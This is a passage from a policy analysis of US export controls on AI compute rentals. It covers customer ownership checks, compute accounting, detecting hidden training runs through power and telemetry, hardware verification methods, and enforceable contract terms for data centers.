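A hypothetical data center in Johor rents 800 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents all of them to a Singapore startup. The startup's founders own 40% of it, and a company in Shenzhen owns the other 60% through an offshore holding company. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so this rental needs a license, but the operator's contract names only the reseller, which really is Singaporean.

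| Link | Record that reveals it | Who can get the record |
|---|---|---|
| Operator to reseller | The operator's contract and invoices | The operator |
| Reseller to startup | The reseller's contract and invoices | The reseller, unless its contract lets the operator ask |
| Startup to holding company | Singapore's company register, which lists shareholders | Anyone, for a fee |
| Holding company to Shenzhen company | The holding company's list of shareholders | The holding company and the agent that registered it |

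An operator may be unable to identify the customers of a reseller. Katten treats an "opaque reseller" as a warning sign and advises operators to write contracts that ban resale to restricted-country companies and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A total ban on resale would be simpler to check, but the operator would lose an ordinary source of business.

The last link is harder to confirm because the offshore territory does not publish shareholders. The operator can ask the startup for a certified copy of the holding company's share register, but the copy could be forged, so the operator should confirm it with the registration agent. If the Shenzhen company is listed on a stock exchange, the operator can also check whether its annual report names the holding company as a subsidiary. Other possible evidence of a link includes a director or address shared by the two companies,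 or the startup's rent being paid from a Shenzhen bank account.

Any of these clues may be missing. Commercial screening platforms look for such connections in bulk, but Avellar and Grunewald note that a platform with old or incomplete data can miss a well-hidden owner. If the operator still cannot identify the parent, it has to decide whether to refuse the rental. If it cannot answer its chip supplier's questions, the supplier will face the presumption of knowledge.

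Ownership percentages can mislead a checker even when every register is open. If the Shenzhen company owned 60% of the holding company instead of all of it, its share of the startup would be 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Software that multiplies the stakes and flags only totals above 50% would clear the startup, even though the Shenzhen company would still control it through the holding company.

### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

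The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer under a written program. Before opening an account, the company would have collected the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it connected. Payment and connection records would have been useful in the Singapore example, because the startup creates them by using the service.

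The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The November rule instead depends on where a parent company has its headquarters. Under the proposal, if thousands of small investors owned the Shenzhen company, none of them would have reached 25%, and the cloud company would have had to work out who had substantial control.

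American companies would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar programs. Each program would have needed rules for customers whose identity remained in doubt, including when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners, and cloud companies would have had to recheck customer information periodically.

For export control purposes, the proposal had a large gap because it covered only American providers and their resellers. It would not have covered a Malaysian-owned data center selling its own capacity. The November rule reaches that data center because the data center needs more chips.

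Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted, in an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The proposal relied partly on the 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

### One parent behind several customers

An operator that checks each customer separately can miss how much one parent company is renting in total. Suppose a Shenzhen company rents 300 H100s in one data center under its own name, 300 through a Singapore subsidiary and 300 through a Dutch one. An operator that recognizes only the first customer as Chinese counts 4.7 million TPP, but tracing all three to the parent brings the count to 14.2 million, which requires a license. Katten therefore advises operators to track compute by customer group.

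The same company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers in three countries. It would have 2,100 chips, nearly three times the number that triggers the rule at one site, and each provider would correctly report that it was under the threshold. This seems to be lawful, because BIS adds up computing by data center and by linked data centers, not by customer. That could change if the customer joined the three sites into one system, since BIS might then call them linked, but no single provider would necessarily know that the customer had joined them.

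### Sharing information between providers

Providers could notice such a customer if they shared information about their customers, as banks do. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Taking part is voluntary, and the law protects participants from lawsuits over what they share. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar platform for cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) also borrows from banking in the fuller version of its proposed customer checks.

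Competition law is one obstacle to cloud companies sharing customer information, because rivals that swap lists of customers and volumes could use them to divide the market or coordinate prices. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law. Providers could also limit what they share by reporting each large customer's ultimate parent and chip count, without prices, to a neutral body that would say only whether the combined total exceeds a limit. The body should not disclose the total, because if only two providers served a customer, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

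Customers also object on privacy grounds, because the amount of computing a company rents can reveal its plans. Egan and Heim argue that providers already know how much each customer uses, so oversight need not reduce privacy. This answers the objection well when a provider checks its own customers, but less well when it shares the information, because someone outside the contract then learns something new. The 2024 proposal would generally have kept identification records from third parties, while letting American providers share information about threats with one another.

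Exchanging codes instead of company names gives limited protection. If providers converted each company's registration number into a fixed code, anyone could convert every number in a public register the same way and look for matches. The neutral body would need to do the matching with a secret key that the providers don't have.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. A company whose name resembles that of a listed party could lose access everywhere at once, so it would need a quick way to challenge a match. With those limits, a yes-or-no service looks worth having for the largest rentals. For now, its main value would be showing BIS the total computing each parent company obtains, which the current rule doesn't count.

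### Auditing the provider's checks

A provider loses money when it rejects a customer, so someone else has to check its files. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies selling chips upload a report on each large customer to a BIS platform. Because a seller could avoid scrutiny by not reporting a customer, software would compare the reports with export licenses, invoices and shipment filings, and flag any buyer that received chips but has no report. BIS staff would then review the high-risk cases.

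Chip rentals leave no shipping record, but they can be checked by comparing the hours billed with the operator's total capacity. Suppose an operator has 5,000 H100s, which can supply 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the customers on file paid for 2.4 million and repairs and idle time account for another 360,000, then 840,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 1,167 chips running all month. The operator may have an explanation, such as its own research, or it may have a customer it has no file on. This comparison cannot detect a customer whose file names a false owner, because that customer's hours are included in the billed total.

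An auditor has to repeat the trace to find false owners. A random sample works less well here than it does for missing chips, because there may be very few dishonest customers. If four of an operator's 400 customers conceal a Chinese parent, checking 59 files at random gives only about a 47% chance of finding one. But big rentals matter most, so an auditor could trace every customer with more than, say, 50 H100s and sample the rest. A parent would then have to split its rental among at least 16 small customers to cross the threshold unnoticed.

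### Private auditors and who pays them

BIS has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across everything it controls. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors accredited by BIS. Accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could apply. BIS would approve the auditors' plans in advance, and the auditors would make random visits and report evidence of violations to BIS.

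By one estimate, about 70 visits a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The visits would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 for each of 840 visits a year, which may be enough for an inspector to count servers. Auditing remote users would probably cost more, because tracing tenants through resellers and offshore companies would take longer. Even at ten times the price, the audits would cost only 0.05% of the chips' purchase price.

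The importer would choose and pay the firm that inspects it. An auditor that reports a hidden Shenzhen tenant could lose the client, and other importers might prefer a more lenient firm. Under the proposal, BIS could penalize auditors that don't carry out their approved plans. This would deter a firm from skipping visits, but a firm could make every visit and still accept a weak explanation of who owns a tenant.

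Some evidence from the clothing industry suggests that the auditor's employer matters. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that when a global apparel brand inspected working conditions at its suppliers, its own auditors recorded more violations than outside ones, which Palmarozzo interprets as higher quality. The nearest equivalent for chips would be BIS's own inspectors, whom Aarne and Grunewald consider too few. As a compromise, importers could pay into a fund for audits and BIS could assign the auditors. BIS could also repeat a few audits itself each year and withdraw accreditation from firms that had missed something obvious.

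All of this depends on BIS supervising the auditors well. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to do so. Its recent record is not encouraging. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong (Salehi, 2026, *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*). BIS accepted the recommendations and says it is correcting the problems.

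### How often the checks work

There seems to be no published figure for how often customer checks catch a concealed owner. Avellar and Grunewald rate both enhanced checks and audits of them as moderately effective, meaning that a sophisticated actor can evade them, but they base these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. Aarne and Grunewald cite an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Many of those chips presumably went through a seller that accepted a false customer or chose not to ask. The estimate shows that the checks failed often, but not what share of attempts they stopped. A provider that rents out computing capacity also has longer to notice a false customer than a chip seller does.

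Banks have been tracing owners for much longer, but they can't count the concealed owners they miss either. A government could measure what share of concealed owners providers catch by setting up 50 decoy startups with hidden parent companies in restricted countries and having them apply to rent chips. If providers accepted 20, the checks would have caught 60%. The result would apply only to disguises about as good as the decoys', and a state-backed company could probably afford better ones.

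## Checking what the capacity is used for

A provider that has identified a customer correctly still does not know what the customer does with the chips. How much the provider can find out depends mostly on what it sells.

### What providers can see

A provider that rents out whole servers controls the building, the machines and the network, while the customer chooses the programs. Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to establish which data the providers hold:

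| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, but probably at the cost of slower computing |
| Server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at the cost of slower computing |
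| Content | Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

The last row would answer most questions about purpose, but providers design their services so that they cannot normally look at it.

A company that sells answers from a model it runs, as Anthropic does, has more evidence because every request and reply passes through its own software. It can scan them for forbidden subjects, but it cannot see what the customer does with an answer. If it rents its servers from a cloud provider, the evidence is split between the two companies. The cloud provider might know that 2,000 chips were busy all week, and the model company might know that one customer kept asking about ammunition stocks. Neither would know both facts unless a contract required them to share information.

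Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that a provider has allocated to each customer as moderately effective.

### Counting operations

*Compute accounting* means estimating how many operations a customer has carried out. The basic formula is

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. A customer that rents 750 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% utilization therefore carries out

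750 × (989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and it can estimate utilization from counters on the chips. Without the counters, it can assume 100% utilization, which gives a ceiling of about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Either figure is only an upper limit on the size of any one model, because the customer may have divided the work among dozens of projects.

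These 750 chips stay just under the American rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which limits speed but not total work. Over three years they would carry out 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about twelve times as many as in the 90-day rental. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 43 such rentals, whether the customer held them one after another or spread them over many providers.

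Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the speed of a customer's cluster and the total computation the customer uses. A customer that moves a half-trained model from one provider to the next keeps its total low at each, but its cluster's speed may still be unusually high. The speed of a 750-chip cluster, however, would look ordinary.

The count also depends on the number format. NVIDIA's older A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, so a customer that switches to the shorter format can double its count on the same hardware. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying speed by the number of bits, but a limit on total operations has to specify the format.

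A verifier that distrusts the operator's records could try to estimate the amount of computation with its own power meter. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a declared job could take anywhere from 70 to 100 kilowatt-hours. If the meter reads 100, the operator may have run the job inefficiently, or it may have used 70 for the job and 30 for something else.

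*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100s to calculate how much work an operator could hide from a power meter. In the worst case, the hidden work was 1.16 times everything the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The worst case combines extremes that may not occur together on a real machine, but a schedule designed to produce a misleading reading still hid at least 0.41 times that full-speed output. When the verifier could restrict how the operator ran the chips and re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. For 750 H100s, that is the full-speed output of about 44 chips, if H100s behave like A100s.

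### Telling training from inference

The simplest clue to how a customer will use the capacity is the order itself. Heim and colleagues note that a customer asking for tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them is probably planning a large training run. For smaller orders, checking the use requires evidence from the running machines.

During training, chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results, in a regular cycle that repeats about once a second on a large system. Inference has no such steady cycle because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. Exchanging results during training also creates heavy traffic between servers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), that traffic stays on the internal network, so an outsider monitoring the data center's internet connection would not see it.

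Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to distinguish AI training from other work. They used about 117 hours of recordings of nine readings that NVIDIA chips report routinely, such as power, temperature and memory use. The program was 98.2% accurate across nine chip models, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 87% on the disguised jobs that were hardest to recognize.

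Even 98% accuracy produces many false alarms when hidden training is rare. The classifier caught about 99% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If a provider ran it on 1,000 jobs, including ten of undeclared training, it would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 innocent ones. The provider could question the 40 or so customers, but reporting all of them to a government would be unfair to the innocent ones. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect a declaration for each large job, compare it with the classifier's result and investigate the doubtful cases.

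The readings suit a provider that is checking its tenants, because the provider's own software collects them. An operator under suspicion could replace them with old or invented ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe, which a verifier could own, around the power cables of a single H200. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

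The researchers then disguised training in four ways. For each disguise, they trained a classifier on the other three and tested it on that one. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught 48% to 88%, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a substantial drawback for an operator trying to hide it.

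*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the chip doing each kind of work the operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

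The method depends on the first recording. If the verifier leaves out a kind of declared work, the alarm may sound almost constantly, which at least reveals the problem. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any warning. False alarms may also be a problem. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few to give a reliable rate, but the same rate on each of 750 chips would mean about 2,000 a day.

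One meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the size of a data center's power load, about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, does not identify it as an AI site. The pattern of fluctuations in the load may be more revealing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility and a meter that took at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

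These results are encouraging, but a simulation leaves out much of what happens in a real building. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

A host or supplier could instead make large-scale training impractical, which would leave less to detect. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips, for example 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text in and out, but not the partial results that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but would not need to see any code. Improvements in training across distant sites could weaken this method, and a group of 128 chips can still adjust a small model.

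The distinction between training and inference also matters less as developers gain more capability during inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to separate. A classifier could then correctly distinguish training from inference and still miss the activity that worried the government.

### Testing a declaration

A classifier sorts work into broad types. Four other methods could test a more specific claim, such as "these chips ran this model for these customers".

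Signed logs would come from the chip itself. When the chip starts, it checks that nobody has altered its basic software. It then records what it runs and signs each record with its private key, so the operator cannot change a record unnoticed. An auditor compares the records with the declared jobs. Because the operator controls the machine for years, the auditor has to be sure that nobody can extract the key or interfere with the recording. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant monitoring this requires does not yet exist.

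Some providers already sell confidential computing to keep customers' work private, but it can also prove particular facts about that work. The customer's program runs in a protected area of the chip that the provider cannot read. The chip calculates and signs a *hash*, a short code derived from the program that changes if anyone changes the program. A regulator that has approved a program can check that the signed hash matches the approved program's hash. For example, a developer could prove that it had run an agreed safety test on a model without showing anyone the model. But if the approved program is a general question-answering service, the regulator cannot learn anything about the questions from the hash.

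A third method covers the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose the following steps:

1. The verifier and the operator install devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. These devices remove places in the traffic where someone could hide a message.
2. The devices calculate hashes of the data and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator can watch that line to make sure that nothing else leaves.
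3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

If the operator misreports 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. The operator could still do undeclared work inside the building, but would have trouble getting the results out unrecorded. One remaining weakness is that they could hide data in the small unpredictable variations in a model's output. The team estimates that, in the worst case, the operator could use this method to get a large model out of a very big cluster in under three days.

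The fourth method is re-running, in which the verifier repeats some declared jobs on its own machines and compares the results. The comparison is difficult because computers round off numbers, so the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. The order of additions in an AI chip often depends on how many requests it is handling at once, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

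An honest operator could fail a check that requires recomputed answers to match the originals exactly. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that answers can match exactly on NVIDIA hardware, with no loss of speed, if the operator avoids one class of operation and records the right details. These include the chip model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. A verifier checking samples would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, whatever the size of the service.

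| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Readiness | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | The chip's designer and factory, and the secrecy of its key | Basic security features are common; tamper-resistant monitoring is missing | No test of a complete system; Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy suggests what genuine readings could reveal |
| Confidential computing | The chip's designer, and the protected area's resistance to attack | On sale in chips such as the H100 | Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had fully validated it for such proofs |
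| Fingerprinting traffic | No processor shared with the operator, but guards who can rule out other connections | A design | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, against 100 gigabits for a typical cable; no hardware demonstration |
| Re-running jobs | The operator's records, and a secure place for the re-run | Closest to use for inference | Exact matches on NVIDIA hardware under the stated conditions |

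Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. This weakness affects the first two methods most. A commercial tenant trying to break a contract would usually have far fewer resources than a state.

Re-running the declared jobs can confirm that they took place, but it cannot show whether the operator also did undeclared work. To rule that out, the verifier also has to show that the declared jobs account for all the computing.

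### Two frameworks for verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine such methods and divides the problem into four tasks. Verifiers would check that declared models and their outputs came from the process the operator described, check that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, account for all the computing in known data centers, and look for hidden data centers.

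Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, each intended to be enough to verify compliance on its own once fully developed. The three technical sources are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

In the sensor-based version, verifiers re-run samples of the declared work, calculate how much computing all of it should have needed, and compare this with the total estimated from the sensors. The 90-day rental of 750 chips provides 1.62 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs accounted for 95% of that, the remaining 81,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 40% utilization, less than an 800th of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run. But the power reading is less precise than this. Even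 the lowest limit that Kimpson and colleagues reached, 0.059, would leave room for about 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> hidden operations.

Much of the technical equipment did not exist when Baker and colleagues wrote. They listed a need for suitable network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures, and a way to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the claimed work. They also wanted tests to detect code written to fool a re-run, and better predictions of how much power a declared job should use. The 2026 studies have made progress on several of these problems, mostly with single chips, simulations and designs.

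The three methods that rely on people need no new technology. Their value depends on how many employees know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

Scher and Thiergart's framework aims to locate AI chips, verify that known data centers are not carrying out large training runs, and confirm that tests of a model are authentic. To check for large training runs, verifiers would first rule out the data centers that could not support one. In the others, they would account for chip-hours until too few were left unexplained for a violation. To authenticate tests, they would use confidential computing to show that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology.

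Both frameworks assume that governments want an agreement enough to open their data centers. Baker and colleagues also limit their framework to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the American license requirement can begin at 758 H100s. For a rental of that size, a provider's own records and an occasional audit are more realistic than tamper-proof enclosures and a secure re-run facility. The export rule also requires the identity of the person or company behind the work, which most of the technical methods leave out.

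### The same computing for logistics and targeting

Suppose an armed force rents chips abroad and declares that it uses a language model to plan deliveries of food and spare parts. Its staff send the model documents and maps, and it returns ranked lists. If they also send it reports on buildings and ask which to strike first, the chips run the same weights on inputs of similar length, and the power draw, memory use and network traffic could be identical. An accurate classifier would label both jobs as inference, a signed log would show the same model for both, and the operation count would not distinguish them.

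Checking terms about effects therefore requires other kinds of evidence. The most direct is the content of the requests. A company that sells model answers can read that content, but one that rents out servers normally cannot. Fingerprinting and re-running could also expose it, because the operator has to submit the original requests and replies to the secure facility.

The content of a request does not always show its purpose. A supply officer or someone choosing targets could ask, "Which of these five sites has the most vehicles outside?" The user can also leave out the purpose, or ask the model only for the harmless parts of a task.

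The volume of replies is a further difficulty. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip in a large inference service can produce 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 750 chips would produce about 130 billion tokens a day, or 130 million replies of 1,000 tokens each. If one reply in a thousand concerned targeting, a random sample of 3,200 replies would have a 96% chance of including at least one. But an armed force might need only 100 such replies a day, and the same sample would then have about a 0.25% chance of including one. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale misreporting but is unlikely to catch a small number of very harmful requests. Software would have to scan every request to find those.

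People inside the organization may know what the capacity is used for without reading any requests. An engineer who set up the service, for example, may have attended the meeting where officers explained its purpose. Journalists relied on sources of this kind in the Microsoft case. A term that forbids targeting would be easier to enforce if it protected staff who report a breach and let the provider interview the customer's technical contacts. But such sources are unpredictable, and a small military team may have no member willing to talk.

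Outside evidence includes public statements, purchase documents, leaked files and the attacks themselves. A provider could compare the times of known strikes with its usage records. If an account's requests rose from 10,000 to 200,000 an hour on the night of an attack, the provider would have good reason to ask questions. The rise would not prove a breach, because an army also moves more fuel and ammunition on such a night, and planning those movements could increase requests too.

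### Reading customers' requests

The objection to content checks is that they would expose much innocent work. A hospital's requests contain patients' records, and a manufacturer's may contain designs that a competitor would pay for. Foreign governments would be especially reluctant to let an American company read their staff's questions. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable. They note that providers do not look at such data without permission unless they must to keep their systems working or to comply with the law. Baker and colleagues add that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of the verifiers.

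One reply is that software can examine the customer's work and report only the result. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a language model could do this on the same machines or on secure hardware next to them. The verifier would receive a short answer, such as "no targeting requests found". Because the model would run locally, the customer would have good evidence that no other information left the site.

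An automated checker would protect an innocent customer's data as long as it made no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged a hospital's requests, the hospital might have to show them to a person to clear itself, which is the exposure the system was meant to prevent. A customer that could test its own requests against it might also learn which ones the checker misses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that researchers still need to collect examples of permitted and forbidden work before anyone can build a good checker.

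Local scanning is most practical for commercial customers, who could accept it as a condition of a large rental or go elsewhere. Armed forces are unlikely to let software approved by another government sort their requests, even if it reports only a yes or a no, because that answer alone could reveal that they were preparing an attack. A host that wants to forbid military targeting may have to choose between excluding military customers and accepting a promise it can rarely check.

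## Writing terms whose breach can be detected

The drafters of an access term can make it easier to check by choosing which event counts as a breach. Suppose a host state wants to keep its data centers from being used in a foreign war. A ban on computing that "supports the war" is hard to check because the breach happens in a foreign headquarters, where the host has no observers. A ban on accounts held by either army is easier to check because the breach happens when the operator opens the account, and the operator's own files record it. However, the ban on accounts also excludes harmless users, such as the armies' hospitals and payroll offices.

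The table compares two terms from military access with two from compute.

| Term | What breaks it | Who could observe that | Who declares compliance | Independent evidence | What the host or supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: strikes on agreed targets only | An aircraft from the base hits another target | The force's commanders, and people near the target | The visiting force | Takeoff times, satellite images of damage | Use of the base |
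| Fuel stop: no ammunition on board | The aircraft lands with ammunition | The crew, and anyone who opens the crates | The visitor's embassy | Aircraft type, route, next airport | Permission for later flights |
| Compute: a limit on chips for restricted-country companies | The operator rents them one chip too many | The operator, if it knows who owns its customers | The customer to the operator, and the operator to its supplier | Company registers, hours billed against total capacity | The customer's account, the operator's next chips |
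| Compute: no choosing of targets | A user picks a target with a model's help | The user's own staff | The customer | Leaks, staff who talk, heavier use on nights of attacks | The customer's account, the operator's next chips |

### How far the comparison carries

The case for treating compute like a military base or an air route has four premises: the host cannot fully inspect the user, it relies on the user's declarations, outsiders can sometimes see enough to test those declarations, and the user complies because it wants to keep its access.

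Like countries that host foreign military aircraft, compute providers admit users they cannot fully inspect, but they could set stricter terms for commercial tenants than a host is likely to get from a foreign air force. A state aircraft has legal immunity, so officials need the captain's consent to open the hold. A commercial tenant has only the privacy that its contract and local law give it, and the provider can write a contract that gives less. The provider also owns the servers and can record their power use for the whole rental, whereas a host cannot read a visiting bomber's instruments. Armed forces that rent compute would probably resist stricter terms as firmly as they resist searches.

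Terms on AI computing depend on declarations almost as much as nuclear agreements do, and vague wording carries the same risk. Japan and the United States disagreed for decades over what counted as "introduction" of a nuclear weapon. The November rule does not define a "significant volume" of computing, which could lead to the same kind of dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the chips it provides to separate restricted customers. An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 500 H100s, might declare in good faith that it is under the threshold, while BIS counts 1,000 chips and finds it over. A contract can remove the doubt by stating the threshold as a number of chips across all such customers combined.

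The third premise is much weaker for compute. A flight has a time, a route and an aircraft that people can see, which is how reporters found American planes missing from Ireland's statistics. Computing goes on day and night inside a closed building, which looks the same from the road if the operator replaces a Malaysian bank with a Shenzhen developer as a customer. A large site also runs too many jobs for a host to clear each one, as it does each flight, so the host has to approve a customer for a period and ask for regular reports.

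Withdrawing access works best against a user who needs it repeatedly, as a bomber needs a runway for each mission. A customer that has finished training a model can copy the weights abroad in under an hour and no longer needs the training cluster, so reports on its computing have to arrive before training ends. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's total computing twice a year. At 40% utilization, 20,000 H100s would complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 146 days, so a customer could start and finish between two reports. Monthly reports would leave almost four months to act. Withdrawal works better against a customer running inference, which needs chips every day, though that customer can load the same weights onto another provider's chips.

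The military cases are thus useful for understanding how declarations go wrong, but not for estimating how often outsiders will notice a false one, since outsiders see even less of a data center than of an airfield.

### A data center with 20,000 chips

Suppose a local company in a third country, neither the United States nor a restricted country, buys 20,000 H100s from an American supplier. It accepts three terms: the chips will stay where they are, companies from restricted countries will stay under a capacity limit, and no one will use the chips to support strikes on a named state, State X.

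**The chips stay on site.** The term should list the chips' serial numbers and require the operator to report any removal within, say, five days. If 758 chips had been removed, enough to exceed the American threshold elsewhere, an inspector who checked 78 of the listed chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At five minutes a chip, the inspection would take about a day.

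A clean result confirms that the sampled chips were there on that day. It also makes a large diversion hard to hide, because the operator would need convincing replicas or have to return the chips in time. Smaller losses could still go undetected. If 100 chips were missing, 78 checks would find nothing about two times in three. Daily signed replies to a server at a known location could reveal that 100 chips had stopped responding, but NVIDIA's current service cannot provide signed replies from H100s. The supplier could get better evidence of compliance with this term by selling a newer model.

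A usable version of the term "Restricted-country companies stay under the limit" would read, "Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country may together use no more than 757 chips at any time." The operator would report each customer's parent and chip count every month, and an auditor would trace the owners of every customer with more than 50 chips.

The auditor would also compare billed hours with capacity. The site can supply 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and 758 chips use about 546,000 of them, or 3.8%. If the operator reports that a tenth of its capacity was idle or under repair, that is more than twice the capacity a hidden customer of that size would need. The term should therefore require the operator to keep usage records for chips it reports as idle too, and the auditor should test a sample of them.

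These checks can confirm that the hours add up and that customers with open share registers have the parents they claim. They also make it harder to hide an owner, since a Chinese parent would need either offshore companies with believable accounts or at least 16 small customers that look unrelated. They don't show how many hidden owners still get through, or how many honest-looking tenants are training models for a client in Shanghai, unless the term requires tenants to declare such clients.

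The answer also depends on what the operator rents out. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that colocation operators, which provide the building while tenants supply the servers, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Such an operator cannot honestly promise to keep the limit, so the supplier would need a promise from the tenant that owns the servers.

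**No work supports strikes on State X.** A customer check can confirm that no account is in the name of an armed force attacking State X. An army that wanted to use the site would then need a front company, which takes effort and might leave traces. It would still be unknown whether any answer from a model helped someone choose a target, because a hundred such replies a day would be too few to notice among the billions that 20,000 chips can produce. The army might not even need this site. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying end uses, such as weapons of mass destruction, may not take exceptionally large amounts of compute. Sorting a few hundred images takes far less.

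The host can do better by replacing the promise about strikes with duties that leave records:

- The operator accepts no armed force, defense ministry or military contractor of a state that is fighting State X.
- The operator keeps usage records for a year and gives the host the records for any dates it names.
- The operator may not punish staff who report a suspected breach to the host.

If missiles hit State X on March 3, the host could ask for that week's records and question any customer whose use had jumped. Even with all three duties, the host's ministers could truthfully tell their parliament only that they had found no sign of military use, not that the data center had played no part in the war.

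### Suspension, refusal of further chips and penalties

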